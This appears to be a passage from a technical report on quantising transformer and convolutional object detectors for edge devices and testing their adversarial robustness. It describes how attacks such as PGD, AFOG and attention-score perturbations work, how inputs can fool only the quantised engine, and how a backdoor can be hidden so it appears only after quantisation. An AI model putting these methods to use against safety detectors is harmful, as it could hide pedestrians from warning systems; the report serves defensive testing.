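### A different model on each chip

Two chips can give different answers even when they run the same quantised file. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on several processors, using the same 1,000 images. In FP32, every pair of processors tested agreed on all 1,000 images. In INT8, two Arm processors that shared a kernel still agreed on every image, but pairs with different kernels disagreed on 35 to 42. The integer sums are exact, so the differences probably come from rounding when each kernel rescales the result. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

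Some accelerators replace the developer's scales. When Shin supplied a quantised ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's toolchain, the model compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy on the chip was 0.5% instead of 75%. With Qualcomm's own quantiser, accuracy was 73.5%. The compiler for another accelerator, the DEEPX DX-M1, stopped with an error when given an externally quantised model, which is safer.

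INT8 doesn't always make a model faster. In Shin's tests, INT8 made the same classifier run 1.8 times as fast on a Raspberry Pi 5 but 1.7 times slower on an older Arm core that lacks an instruction for adding up 8-bit products. Shin tested one unit of each device, so the exact ratios may vary.

### DETR's collapse in 8 bits

Convolutional detectors usually lose a modest amount of accuracy when quantized. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) found that YOLO models in INT8 lost about 3 to 7% of their mAP and ran 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast.

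DETR lost far more accuracy. Shin quantised the ResNet-50 version using a common method, with per-channel weights, per-tensor activations and MinMax calibration on 100 images. On COCO's 5,000 validation images, mAP fell from 0.4207 to 0.2402 on a desktop graphics card and from 0.4237 to 0.2383 on a Jetson AGX Orin. The drop was largest for small objects, at 77 to 85%. For the glasses, these would include distant cyclists and thin branches.

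Developers often keep attention's matrix products in floating point because attention is an obvious possible cause of the accuracy loss. When Shin did this for all 36 products that compute attention scores, mAP rose only to 0.2438, recovering about 2% of the loss. Quantising only the backbone gave an mAP of 0.2653, and quantising only the transformer gave 0.2391. Quantising either part is enough to cause most of the loss, so keeping just one of them in floating point recovers little accuracy.

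The calibration method seems to matter more. DEEPX's toolchain also quantised the backbone, along with the first attention block, yet mAP stayed at 0.44. It used a moving average instead of MinMax, and all its calibration images had the same size. Shin concludes that a few extreme activations made the scales coarser under MinMax. This is plausible, but the two runs also differed in software and test images. A cleaner experiment would change only the calibrator.

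DEEPX got its result with a toolchain that left most of the transformer in FP32 on the host processor, and each frame took about a second. The warehouse forklift would travel 3 metres in that time.

Shin also tried SmoothQuant, which divides activation channels with large values by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant. This leaves the layer's output unchanged but lets the activations fit a finer scale. Simulated results are a poor guide to performance on a device, though. SmoothQuant recovered 59.9% of the lost accuracy in simulation but only about 9% on the Jetson. The 8-bit engine that Shin could build there quantised only some of the operations, and SmoothQuant could not correct most of the remaining error.

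Better quantisers can avoid most of the accuracy loss that some default recipes cause when converting DETR to 8 bits. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (Le, Szczepanski and Poreba, 2026) lists published results for other methods, including QwT, which adds small correction modules and keeps an 8-bit DETR at 41.7 mAP. Another method reaches 46.3 mAP with an 8-bit RT-DETR. Both leave some operations in floating point, and the comparison doesn't include speeds on devices.

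FP16 is the simplest choice on a Jetson. Shin measured 13 milliseconds per frame for DETR in FP16 on the AGX Orin's GPU, and INT8 was barely faster in the fruit-detector tests described earlier. FP16 should also lose little accuracy. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared an FP16 engine with the FP32 model on a Jetson Orin Nano, using a small YOLO detector. The FP16 engine still found every fruit, and its boxes overlapped the FP32 model's with an average IoU of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.946.

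Larger convolutional models can also lose more accuracy when quantised. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, quantised YOLOv8 detectors of two sizes and tested them on a desktop GPU. The large model lost 23.4% of its mAP50, and its precision fell from 0.718 to 0.546, so almost half of its detections were false. The small models lost less than 6% and ended up more accurate than the large one.

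### Coordinates and scores on one scale

A quantised detector can also stop detecting objects completely. Kaur and colleagues ran YOLO26n, a detector that needs no NMS, on a Raspberry Pi 4. Quantising the whole network cut detection time from 1,929 to 793 milliseconds, the fastest of the versions they tested on that board, but the quantised network detected no objects in any image.

The cause was the format of the output. For each detection, the network wrote the box coordinates, which run from 0 to 640 pixels, into the same tensor as the confidence score, which runs from 0 to 1. Per-tensor quantisation gave them a common scale. To cover 640 pixels with 255 steps, the step must be at least

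$$s \ge \frac{640}{255} \approx 2.51$$

Rounding turns any value smaller than half a step into zero. With a step of 2.51, half a step is 1.25, and no score can exceed 1, so every score becomes zero. The measured step was even larger, at 7.71, because the calibrated range was much wider than 640. A score of 0.85 was about a ninth of that step.

Choosing a different calibration method does not solve the problem. A score of 0.85 stays above zero only if the quantization step is 1.7 or less, and 255 steps of that size cover only 434 pixels. The detector would then misplace any object in the right-hand third of the image, and a score of 0.8 would still round to zero. Quantizing weights per channel doesn't help because the output is an activation.

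Kaur and colleagues fixed the detector by leaving the detection head, the final part of the network, in FP32. It then ran 1.37 times as fast as the original. They measured the error in estimated cucumber length, not mAP. This error rose from 0.82 to 1.12 centimetres, but with only seven cucumbers the difference could be due to chance.

They warn that the same failure threatens NMS-free detectors in general, including DETR, but whether it affects DETR depends on how the developer exports the model. The original DETR avoids the failure because it outputs box positions as fractions of the image size, separately from the class scores. The failure can occur if an export script converts the boxes to pixels and joins them to the scores. Developers can prevent this by keeping two output tensors, or by converting to pixels after the quantised part of the model.

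Even then, 8 bits are coarse for box positions. If the fractions have 255 steps, each edge of a box in a 640-pixel image can be off by 1.25 pixels. The height of a cyclist 30 pixels tall could therefore be wrong by 2.5 pixels, which would shift a distance estimate based on it by about 8%. This makes it worth using a few more bits for box outputs.

### Detectors without any floating point

Some small accelerators can only compute with integers, so the difficult parts of a model cannot stay in floating point. Le, Szczepanski and Poreba built an integer-only version of LW-DETR, a lightweight transformer detector. They first tried integer operations designed for classifiers, which almost destroyed the detector's accuracy. The table shows mAP on COCO for three model sizes.

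| Model size | Original, FP32 | Classifier operations, integer-only | Redesigned operations, post-training | Redesigned operations, quantisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 42.6 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 37.9 |
| Small | 48.0 | 1.3 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 52.5 | 3.6 | 44.0 | 47.1 |

They traced the collapse to three operations. The first was GELU, an encoder function that processes each value separately. But the integer version subtracted the largest value in a group from the others before approximating an exponential, so one large value pushed the rest into a range where the approximation was poor. The redesigned version checks only each value's own sign.

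The softmax in the attention formula failed for another reason. It divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, and the integer version did this by multiplying by the sum's rounded reciprocal. When the sum grew too large for 32-bit arithmetic, the reciprocal rounded to zero. A shift chosen during calibration now keeps the sum within range.

The projector, which combines features from several encoder layers, had a milder form of the shared-scale problem. Some layers produced much larger values than others, so the shared scale left few quantisation steps for the small values. With only the projector's convolution quantised, the medium model scored 37.6. Giving each layer's features their own scale raised the score to 49.1.

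The finished detectors need about 3.6 times less memory than the originals, but they still lose more accuracy on small objects than on large ones. After quantisation-aware training, the medium model's AP was 19% below the original for small objects and 8% below for large ones. Part of that loss may occur because the integer version reads the nearest feature cell, while the original interpolates between four. If memory is the limit, a larger integer model is still a better choice than a smaller FP32 one. The medium integer model takes 30 megabytes and scores 47.1, whereas the tiny FP32 model takes 46 megabytes and scores 42.6.

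Le, Szczepanski and Poreba trained and tested their model on server GPUs. They checked that its operations match those documented for the Ethos-U85, an Arm accelerator, but did not compile the model for that chip or measure its speed on it.

### Does quantisation weaken attacks?

Rounding to 8 bits removes tiny changes but protects only weakly against adversarial perturbations. Storing the input in 8 bits leaves a perturbation of 8/255 intact, because the change is eight whole steps. Deeper in the network, rounding can remove a small change, but it can also enlarge one that just crosses the boundary between two steps.

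The available measurements are for classifiers. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, attacked one with a 20-step gradient method and a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. Accuracy fell to 3.2% for the full-precision model and 8.3% after post-training quantisation, but only to 52.6% after quantisation-aware training. The last figure may overstate the model's robustness, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives a simple gradient attack no direction to follow. An attacker can get around this by treating the slope as one.

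Adversarial patches can still work after a model is quantised. Guesmi and colleagues optimised patches on 32-bit ImageNet classifiers and applied them to quantised versions. For Swin-S, a transformer, the attack success rate fell from 91.8% to 62.1% at 8 bits. For two convolutional networks, it was still 50 to 66% at 2 bits, a precision too low for most practical uses. The researchers did not adapt their patches to the quantised models. An attacker who extracts the engine from a device could do so, and would probably regain some of the lost success.

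Quantisation can also undermine a defence. Training a classifier on images with adversarial patches cut the patches' success rate from 88% to 40%, and quantising the classifier afterwards raised it slightly, to 45%. But patches made on a 4-bit model, which were not included in the training, succeeded 75% of the time. Guesmi and colleagues therefore propose QADT-R, a training method that creates patches on quantised models, changes the precision during training, and adds random disturbances to the gradients. They report success rates up to 25% lower than with earlier defences, with less than 2% lost in accuracy on clean images. Their experiments cover only classification, so the method would need testing on a detector. It would also need testing against an adaptive attack, because disturbing the gradients can make a weak attack fail without stopping a determined attacker.

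### Inputs that fool only the device

An attacker can exploit the difference between the trained model and its converted version. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, compared three image classifiers with their 8-bit versions. Accuracy differed by only about two percentage points, but for 6.3 to 8.1% of images, one version was right and the other wrong. Their attack, DIVA, searches for perturbations that widen this gap. In outline, it solves

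$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f_{\text{edge}}(x+\delta),\, y\big) - c\,L\big(f_{\text{orig}}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The first term rewards errors on the device. The second, weighted by a constant c, keeps the original model's answer correct.

When the attacker had access to both models, DIVA succeeded in 92 to 97% of cases, fooling the quantised model while the original stayed correct. With access to only the quantised model, the attacker trained a substitute for the original and succeeded in 71 to 96% of cases. With access to neither, the rate was 30 to 77%. All these tests altered pixels directly and used classifiers, including one for face recognition, so they provide little evidence about patches placed in front of a detector's camera.

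The attack reveals a weakness in how companies investigate incidents. If a wearer reports a missed obstacle and engineers replay the recording on the original model, they may see a correct detection and blame something else. They should replay it using the deployed engine on the same type of chip.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, such as ignoring anyone who wears a certain symbol. An attacker can use quantisation to hide a backdoor from tests of the original model. If the quantisation step is 0.01, for example, every weight between 0.365 and 0.375 becomes the integer 37. The attacker can train a model with a backdoor, record the integers its weights round to, and then continue training until the floating-point model behaves normally, while keeping every weight inside its rounding interval. The published model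 passes its tests, but the backdoor returns when a developer quantises it.

The attacker needs a developer to download the model, but doesn't need access to the device or the conversion software. The attacker also needs a good guess at the scales, which is easier because common toolchains compute weight scales from the weights. Only experiments can show whether the intervals leave enough room to hide a backdoor in a transformer detector.

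Ordinary tests of the engine will probably miss such a backdoor, because their images do not contain the trigger. Developers can reduce the risk by taking weights only from sources they trust. Further training on their own data before quantisation may also help, because it moves weights out of the intervals the attacker chose. Small updates, however, may leave most weights in those intervals.

### Accepting a deployed engine

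The acceptance test compares the trained model with the engine on the actual device, using images that were not used in training or calibration. Both must receive images prepared in the same way. In one of Shin's classifier tests, changing how images were resized and cropped changed accuracy by 1.07 points, while quantisation changed it by only 0.12 points.

1. Confirm that the engine runs where it should. List the processor and number format of every layer, and compare the speed with expectations. Shin found a set-up that listed TensorRT as available but silently ran on the CPU, taking 11.8 milliseconds instead of 0.4.

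2. Test each stage of the conversion separately: the exported FP32 model, the FP16 engine and the INT8 engine. If accuracy drops, the tester then knows which stage to fix.

3. Compare AP and recall for each class and object size. An average over all objects can hide the loss of small cyclists behind good results for large cars.

4. Compare precision and recall at the confidence threshold the device uses. One small model that Karjol and Hanna quantised rose in precision from 0.716 to 0.748, but its recall fell from 0.483 to 0.423. If the scores have merely shifted, a new threshold may restore the balance, and the tester must then repeat the comparison.

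5. Pair the results object by object. Suppose the trained model finds 900 of 1,000 cyclists and the engine finds 890. The engine may have lost 10, or it may have lost 60 and gained 50 others. The second engine is much less predictable, and its 60 lost cyclists deserve a closer look. For objects that both versions find, compare the confidence scores and the box heights.

6. Run whole video sequences through the tracker. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, quantised parts of a query-based detector for warehouses with forklifts. With the backbone and the layers that merge its features in INT8, the overall tracking score rose slightly, from 47.0 to 47.8. But the average time for which the system followed a person without losing their identity fell from 60 to 12 seconds. The figures come from 100 seconds of synthetic video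 on a server GPU, and partly quantised versions varied between 43 and 75 seconds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The team should set the limits before it sees the results, and make them strictest for the objects that are most harmful to miss. Testing a strict limit takes many examples. To show with 95% confidence that the engine misses fewer than 1% of the cyclists that the trained model finds, a tester needs about 300 different such cyclists, and the engine must miss none of them.

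A passed test applies only to one engine on one type of chip, so the manufacturer should test again even if only the compiler version or calibration set changes. It should also keep a copy of each released engine and a working device of each type so that it can reproduce reported failures.

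## Testing against small pixel changes

A detector that passes its acceptance test on ordinary images can still fail on altered images that look identical to a person. To measure this weakness, a tester searches, as an attacker would, for the most damaging change to each test image within a perturbation budget ε, then counts the objects the detector still finds.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard version of the step-by-step search described earlier is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with random noise δ₀ inside the budget and applies the same update in every round:

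$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{clip}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f(x+\delta_k),\,y)\big),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\Big)$$

Here α is the step size. The tester computes the gradient of the loss with backpropagation, the same method used to compute gradients in training. The "projection" step clips the pixel changes to the budget. After each round, the tester also clips each pixel value to the range from black to full brightness.

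Take a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step of α = 2/255. A colour value that starts three intensity levels above the original, and whose slope stays positive, moves to +5, +7 and then +8, where the budget stops it. Crossing the range from −8 to +8 takes eight rounds, so ten rounds are enough for every value to reach either end. Canady, Zhou and colleagues tested small detectors such as YOLOv3-tiny in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*. They give 8/255 to 32/255 as the usual range of budgets and 2/255 as the conventional step.

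Two other methods often appear beside PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed budget and instead minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$$

where g is a penalty that shrinks as the model moves towards a wrong class. A larger c makes the error more certain and the change more visible.

### What a transformer detector adds

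A classifier gives one answer per image, so its loss is simple. DETR gives 100 answers, and the tester must decide which query to hold responsible for which object. The natural choice is the one-to-one matching σ from training. With true classes c and boxes b, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\Big[-\log \hat p^{\,\ell}_{\sigma(i)}(c_i) + \lambda_1\big\|b_i-\hat b^{\,\ell}_{\sigma(i)}\big\|_1 + \lambda_2\big(1-\text{GIoU}(b_i,\hat b^{\,\ell}_{\sigma(i)})\big)\Big]$$

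The index i runs over the real objects and ℓ over the decoder layers. Raising the first term makes the class wrong, and raising the other two displaces the box. GIoU is a version of IoU that still changes when two boxes don't overlap, so the gradient doesn't disappear once the box has left the object. The class and box terms depend on the same pixels, but their gradients can point in different directions. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) analysed this interaction and its effect on robustness.

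The matching can change during the attack. Suppose query 17 detects a cyclist and the attack suppresses that query. Query 42, which had a slightly worse box, may now detect the cyclist instead. If the tester keeps the original matching, the loss still targets query 17 and the cyclist stays detected. Repeating the matching in every round directs the attack at whichever query currently fits best.

DETR's training attaches a prediction to every decoder layer, not only the last, so an attack can sum losses over all the layers. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu of Clemson University used this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024). Their attack takes one small gradient step, then runs 200 rounds of C&W with box losses from all decoder layers. They tested it on four DETR variants, using COCO and KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car.

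On COCO, their attack left the four variants with 3.4 to 8.4 AP, compared with 6.0 to 7.3 for the stronger of two PGD settings. On KITTI it was clearly weaker than PGD, leaving 6.1 to 7.5 AP against 2.3 to 3.4. The attack changed the images less visibly than PGD did. Intermediate losses are therefore worth adding to a test, but they don't replace plain PGD.

An attacker could also target RT-DETR's query selection, which picks 300 image features as starting points for the decoder's queries. Lowering the scores of the features on a cyclist could prevent any query from starting there. The selection step has no useful gradient because each feature is either chosen or not, so a tester should add a loss on the scores that determine the choice.

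### AFOG and its learned map

The best-known attack on transformer detectors is AFOG, short for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented it at the ICCV conference in 2025. AFOG splits the perturbation into a noise pattern P and a map A that weights it pixel by pixel:

$$x' = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\,(x + A\odot P)$$

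Π keeps the result within the budget. The map A starts at 1 everywhere. Each round updates P with a sign step, as in PGD, and A with its normalised gradient, so pixels with more influence on the loss can gain more weight. The map is part of the attack and is separate from the detector's own attention.

It made the attack 15% more effective on average and 31% at most, but didn't confine it to a few pixels. On DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50), AFOG still changed 97% of pixels, by 0.017 on average against an allowed maximum of 0.031.

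The paper's equations add the gradient and its pseudocode subtracts it. Adding is correct for the loss as the equations define it, and it fits the convention used here, in which the attacker always maximises. The three versions of the attack then differ only in what they maximise:

$$\text{AFOG: } L(f(x'),O) \qquad \text{AFOG-V: } -L(f(x'),\varnothing) \qquad \text{AFOG-F: } -L(f(x'),O_F)$$

O is the detector's own output on the clean image, so the attacker needs no hand-made labels. AFOG moves the detector's output away from O. AFOG-V, the vanishing version, moves the output towards an empty list. AFOG-F, the fabrication version, moves the output towards O_F, a list of all candidate boxes, including those below the confidence threshold, with every score set to 1.

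Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on COCO with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (8/255) and ten rounds. DETR-R50 fell from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP, and EVA, the largest model at over a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 12.2. The attacks reportedly reduced mAP by factors of 2.5 to 37.8, but the highest factor came from AFOG-F on one model, AlignDETR. Ordinary AFOG reduced mAP by a factor of at most about 14.

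Testing with only the ordinary AFOG attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Under that attack, DETA kept 25.6 of its 62.9 mAP and AlignDETR kept 18.1 of 51.4, so both looked far more robust than the other ten detectors. Under the AFOG-V variant, they fell to 3.7 and 1.6 mAP, in line with the others.

All these tests ran on an A100, a server GPU. The detectors were research models with at least 40 million parameters, and none was a real-time model for edge devices.

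### When attention loses the object

Yahn and colleagues also examined DETR's attention during an attack. They chose a point on an elephant and plotted which parts of the image that point attended to in the last encoder layer. At first, the attention followed the animal's outline. By the eighth round, the connection between the point and the rest of the elephant had disappeared. In two examples where the attack failed, the connection remained.

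That is only a correlation. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, tested the idea more directly by ignoring the detector's output and attacking the attention itself. They take the encoder cells that lie inside detected boxes and the raw scores Z = QKᵀ/√d that each cell gives to all others. They then search for the perturbation that brings these scores closest to a corrupted target Z*:

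$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \text{mean}\,\big(Z(x+\delta)-Z^{*}\big)^2$$

The simplest target sets every score to zero. After the softmax, each cell then attends equally to the whole image, and every object cell receives the same average. With AFOG's budget and number of rounds, this target reduced DETR-R50 to 0.97 mAP. Three other targets, which reverse the scores, shuffle them or move the peak to the least relevant cell, each reduced it to below 3 mAP.

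The attack works better when it targets the scores before the softmax. When the researchers applied the same goal to the attention weights after the softmax, DETR-R50 kept 7.96 mAP. The slope of a softmax weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), or about 0.0025 for a weight of 1/400, so most cells contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few heavily weighted ones dominate it.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention, but their experiment doesn't isolate attention. The perturbation changes pixels, so it also changes the backbone's features, which supply the content that attention mixes. A cleaner test would be to combine the attacked image's features with the clean image's attention weights and check whether the detections return.

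The table compares attacks on DETR-R50, which scores about 42 mAP on clean COCO images.

| Attack | Largest change per colour value | Rounds | mAP left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8/255 | none | 39.9 | Jayasundara and colleagues |
| FGSM | 0.03 (about 8/255) | 1 | 32.7 | Nazeri and colleagues |
| PGD on the class loss | 10/255 | 10 | 7.0 to 9.5, depending on step size | Nazeri and colleagues |
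| C&W with intermediate box losses | no fixed limit | 200 | 8.4 | Nazeri and colleagues |
| AFOG | 8/255 | 10 | 4.1 | Yahn and colleagues |
| Flattened attention scores | 8/255 | 10 | 0.97 | Jayasundara and colleagues |

Random noise barely matters, so the damage comes from the direction of the pixel changes rather than their size. A budget of 8/255 is generous to the attacker, since the attention attack did more harm at 2/255 (two intensity steps) than AFOG did at 8/255.

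### Transfer between detectors

Nazeri and colleagues measure how well a perturbation transfers by dividing the accuracy lost on the target m by the accuracy lost on the source n:

$$TR_{m,n}=\frac{AP^{m}_{\text{clean}}-AP^{m}_{\text{adv}(n)}}{AP^{n}_{\text{clean}}-AP^{n}_{\text{adv}(n)}}$$

PGD lowered DETR-R50's score on COCO from 0.420 to 0.095, a loss of 0.325. The same images lowered the score of DETR-R101, which has a deeper backbone, from 0.435 to 0.090. This loss of 0.345 was 106.2% of DETR-R50's loss, a ratio called the transfer rate. A direct attack on DETR-R101 with the same settings left it at 0.086, so the attacker did almost as much damage without the model's weights as with them. This is bad news for a manufacturer that fine-tunes a public model and relies on keeping its version secret.

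Attacks transferred less well to the convolutional Faster R-CNN. The transfer rate was typically 50 to 70% on COCO and ranged from 72 to 106% on KITTI. PGD images made on DETR-R50 transferred at a rate of 77.6% and reduced Faster R-CNN's AP by 0.259 from 0.553, so transfer described as "limited" still nearly halved its accuracy. Both detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone, which may explain some of the transfer.

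The transfer rate can also mislead. Nazeri and colleagues find that FGSM transfers best to Faster R-CNN and suggest it for black-box attacks. On COCO, FGSM images made with DETR-R50 had a transfer rate of 66.9%, compared with 54.8% for PGD images. But FGSM had done little damage to DETR itself, and Faster R-CNN lost only about 0.085 AP to FGSM, compared with 0.178 to PGD, even though FGSM had the larger perturbation budget. Testers should report the remaining accuracy as well as the transfer rate.

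Attacks also transfer between detectors that use different kinds of attention. DINO, a successor of DETR, uses deformable attention, in which each cell attends to only a few learned positions. Jayasundara and colleagues made perturbations on DETR-R50 and applied them to DINO with the same backbone, lowering DINO's accuracy from 49.2 to 12.2 mAP. Perturbations made on DINO lowered DETR's accuracy from 42.1 to 12.4 mAP.

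Results conflict on how well attacks transfer from convolutional detectors to transformers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks under the same conditions on Pascal VOC. The most effective was OSFD, which distorts a detector's internal features. The table shows how much of its mAP each target detector lost under OSFD.

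| Target | Backbone | Images made on YOLOv3 | Images made on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 89.5% | 93.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| DINO | Swin-L (large transformer) | 27.3% | 15.4% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. The DINO results support this, but DETR is also a transformer detector, and it lost as much accuracy as Faster R-CNN. Mask R-CNN, a conventional detector with a transformer backbone, also lost most of its accuracy. Something besides the transformer must contribute to DINO's resistance, perhaps its size or training. RT-DETR usually has a ResNet backbone, like DETR, so a team shouldn't expect it to be as resistant as DINO.

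*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) also reports strong transfer. Attack images made on YOLOv8x succeeded in 74% of cases against a detector based on the Swin transformer and in 80% against Faster R-CNN. An older attack, DAG, succeeded in 16% on the same task. Attacks often fail to transfer because they are weak rather than because the target is robust.

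### Are transformers more robust?

Attackers with full access to the weights can break both transformer and convolutional detectors. When Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG on convolutional detectors with the same budget, YOLOv3 fell from 83.4 to 2.3 mAP, SSD from 76.1 to 0.5 and Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4. These tests used Pascal VOC, which is easier than COCO, so the results can't be used to rank these detectors against DETR, which scored 4.1. At this budget, the difference would hardly matter to someone relying on the detector.

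None of these studies attacked RT-DETR, D-FINE or RF-DETR, the models a team would most likely put on a device. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues) compared RT-DETR with YOLO11, but with adversarial patches. A team choosing between the two families should attack both candidates on its own images, using equal perturbation budgets small enough that neither detector's accuracy collapses.

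### Who can change pixels after capture

An attacker who can alter individual pixels has already broken into the data path between the camera and the detector, and could instead freeze the picture or replace it with an image of an empty corridor.

Small pixel changes are useful to an attacker because they are hard to notice. A frozen picture may trigger an alarm, and an investigator would notice a replaced scene in the recording. A recording with small pixel changes looks normal and shows a person whom the detector missed for no apparent reason. Protecting the video stream against tampering stops attackers from either replacing the picture or subtly altering it, and for most products this is a better first step than making the model resist pixel changes of 8/255.

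Time is another obstacle. AFOG needed 1.45 seconds per image against DETR-R50 on the A100. In that time, a 30 FPS camera captures about 43 frames and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers about 7 metres, so the perturbation would no longer match the scene. OSFD took 44 seconds per image on an older GPU. One FGSM step should take roughly a tenth of AFOG's time, or about four frames, but it does much less damage.

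An attacker on live video will therefore probably prefer a universal perturbation, which they can compute with PGD by averaging the gradient over many images in every round. Applying it to each 640 by 640 frame then takes only 1.2 million additions, which a phone can easily do in real time. The warehouse camera is an easier target than the glasses, whose view changes with every step. The camera's background never changes, so the attacker can record it for a day and optimise the perturbation for it.

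There is little evidence on how well universal perturbations work against transformers. The only one in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, PhantomSponges, reduced DETR's mAP by 18% and DINO's by 2%. But its designers developed it on YOLO detectors to add phantom boxes and slow the pipeline while preserving real detections, so these results are a poor guide to what a perturbation built to hide people from DETR could do.

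### Errors that make a model look robust

If an attack test finds no weaknesses, the model may be robust or the test may be bad, and bad tests are common.

One frequent error is to apply the limit on pixel changes, ε, on the wrong scale. Many detectors first normalise the image by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. A tester who applies ε = 8/255 after this step allows a change of only 1.8/255 in the real image. Copying ε from a published paper can also cause errors. Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change in one attack and the change per round in another, while a third attack with ε = 5 produced changes of 7. In Nazeri and colleagues' PGD tests, the listed values of 0.03 and 0.1 are step sizes, and the actual limit was 10/255. Testers can avoid both errors by measuring the largest pixel difference between the original image and the finished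 one.

Resizing can also destroy a perturbation. Winter and colleagues attacked DETR with AFOG and a larger budget of 30/255. mAP was 13.2 on the resized image that the attack had worked on, but 66.6 after they scaled the image back to its original dimensions. This result doesn't prove that the pipeline's resizing step protects the detector. An attacker who can insert pixels after that step is unaffected by it, and one who can't may include the resizing in the optimisation.

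Including the defence in this way makes the test an adaptive attack. Let t be everything that happens to the image before the detector, with random settings r, and let D be the score of any alarm that looks for manipulated images. The adaptive attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(f(t_r(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

If the defence resizes images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random sizes. If it uses JPEG compression, which like rounding has no usable gradient, the attacker computes the gradient through a smooth approximation. The λ term steers the attack away from changes that would trigger the defence's alarm. Attacks designed only for the undefended model do not seriously test a defence.

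Some results should make a tester suspect the test itself:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| PGD does no more harm than random noise | The gradient probably doesn't reach the pixels |
| One large step does more harm than many small ones with the same budget | The search is stuck, or the step size is wrong |
| Images made on another model do more harm than a direct attack | The defence hides the gradient without removing the weakness |
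| The detector still finds objects when the budget is unlimited | The attacker could paint the whole image grey, so the search must be failing |

A low mAP can mislead in the opposite direction. When AFOG failed, it most often failed on the central subject of the picture, such as a person. An attack may therefore sharply lower the average over 80 classes while the detector still finds the one pedestrian who matters. To learn whether an attacker can hide that pedestrian, the tester must optimise the attack for that goal.

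### A test protocol

1. Write down the attacker's access, knowledge and goal. For the warehouse, this might be someone on the network who can change the video before resizing, owns a copy of the model, and wants to hide people in the marked zone.

2. Collect a few hundred images of the objects that matter, at the distances where a warning must come, along with complete video sequences. Keep separate footage for computing universal perturbations.

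3. Measure the detector on clean images and with random noise, so that later losses have a baseline.

4. Run PGD on the trained model, with simulated rounding if the engine uses 8-bit integers. Try budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Use separate losses for hiding objects, inventing them and causing general errors, and add the attention loss for a transformer. Increase the number of rounds until the result stops getting worse, repeat from several random starts, and keep the worst outcome for each object. At AFOG's speed, ten rounds on 500 images take 12 minutes on an A100, and 200 rounds from five starts take 20 hours.

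5. Save the attacked images as 8-bit files without lossy compression and play them through the deployed engine on the device. Record mAP, the miss rate at the device's confidence threshold, and the number of phantom objects.

6. Attack the engine without gradients as well, so that the result doesn't depend on transfer from the trained model. Such attacks need many attempts. GARSDC, one of the strongest in Yahn and colleagues' comparison, can take over 3,000 rounds. At 25 milliseconds per frame for RT-DETR R50 on an Orin Nano, and one frame per round, that is 75 seconds per image.

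7. Transfer images from public models of the same family, and from at least one convolutional detector. Winter and colleagues show why one source is not enough. An older attack reduced the copy of YOLOv3 it was made on to 1.9 mAP, but a different implementation of YOLOv3 still scored 59.5.

8. Compute a universal perturbation on the separate footage, add it to the video sequences, and count missed warnings after the tracker. Of all the steps, this comes closest to what an attacker could do to a device in use.

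9. After adding any defence, such as adversarial training or an input filter, repeat the protocol with attacks adapted to it.

An undefended transformer detector will almost certainly fail at 8/255, so a pass or fail result at that budget is uninformative. A more useful result is the smallest budget at which the miss rate for people becomes unacceptable, reported with the attacks and number of rounds used. That budget can only go down as attacks improve. DETR-R50 kept 4.1 mAP under the strongest attack of 2025 in these comparisons and 0.97 under the strongest of 2026, with the same budget and ten rounds in both cases.

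## Testing against patches, light and interference with the camera

An attacker without access to the video data can still change what the camera records by putting up a printed pattern, shining a light on the scene or marking the lens. Distance, lighting and the camera's processing distort anything added this way, so a pattern that works on a stored image may fail on the street. The tester therefore has to film the attack with the device being tested.

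### Optimising a patch for changing conditions

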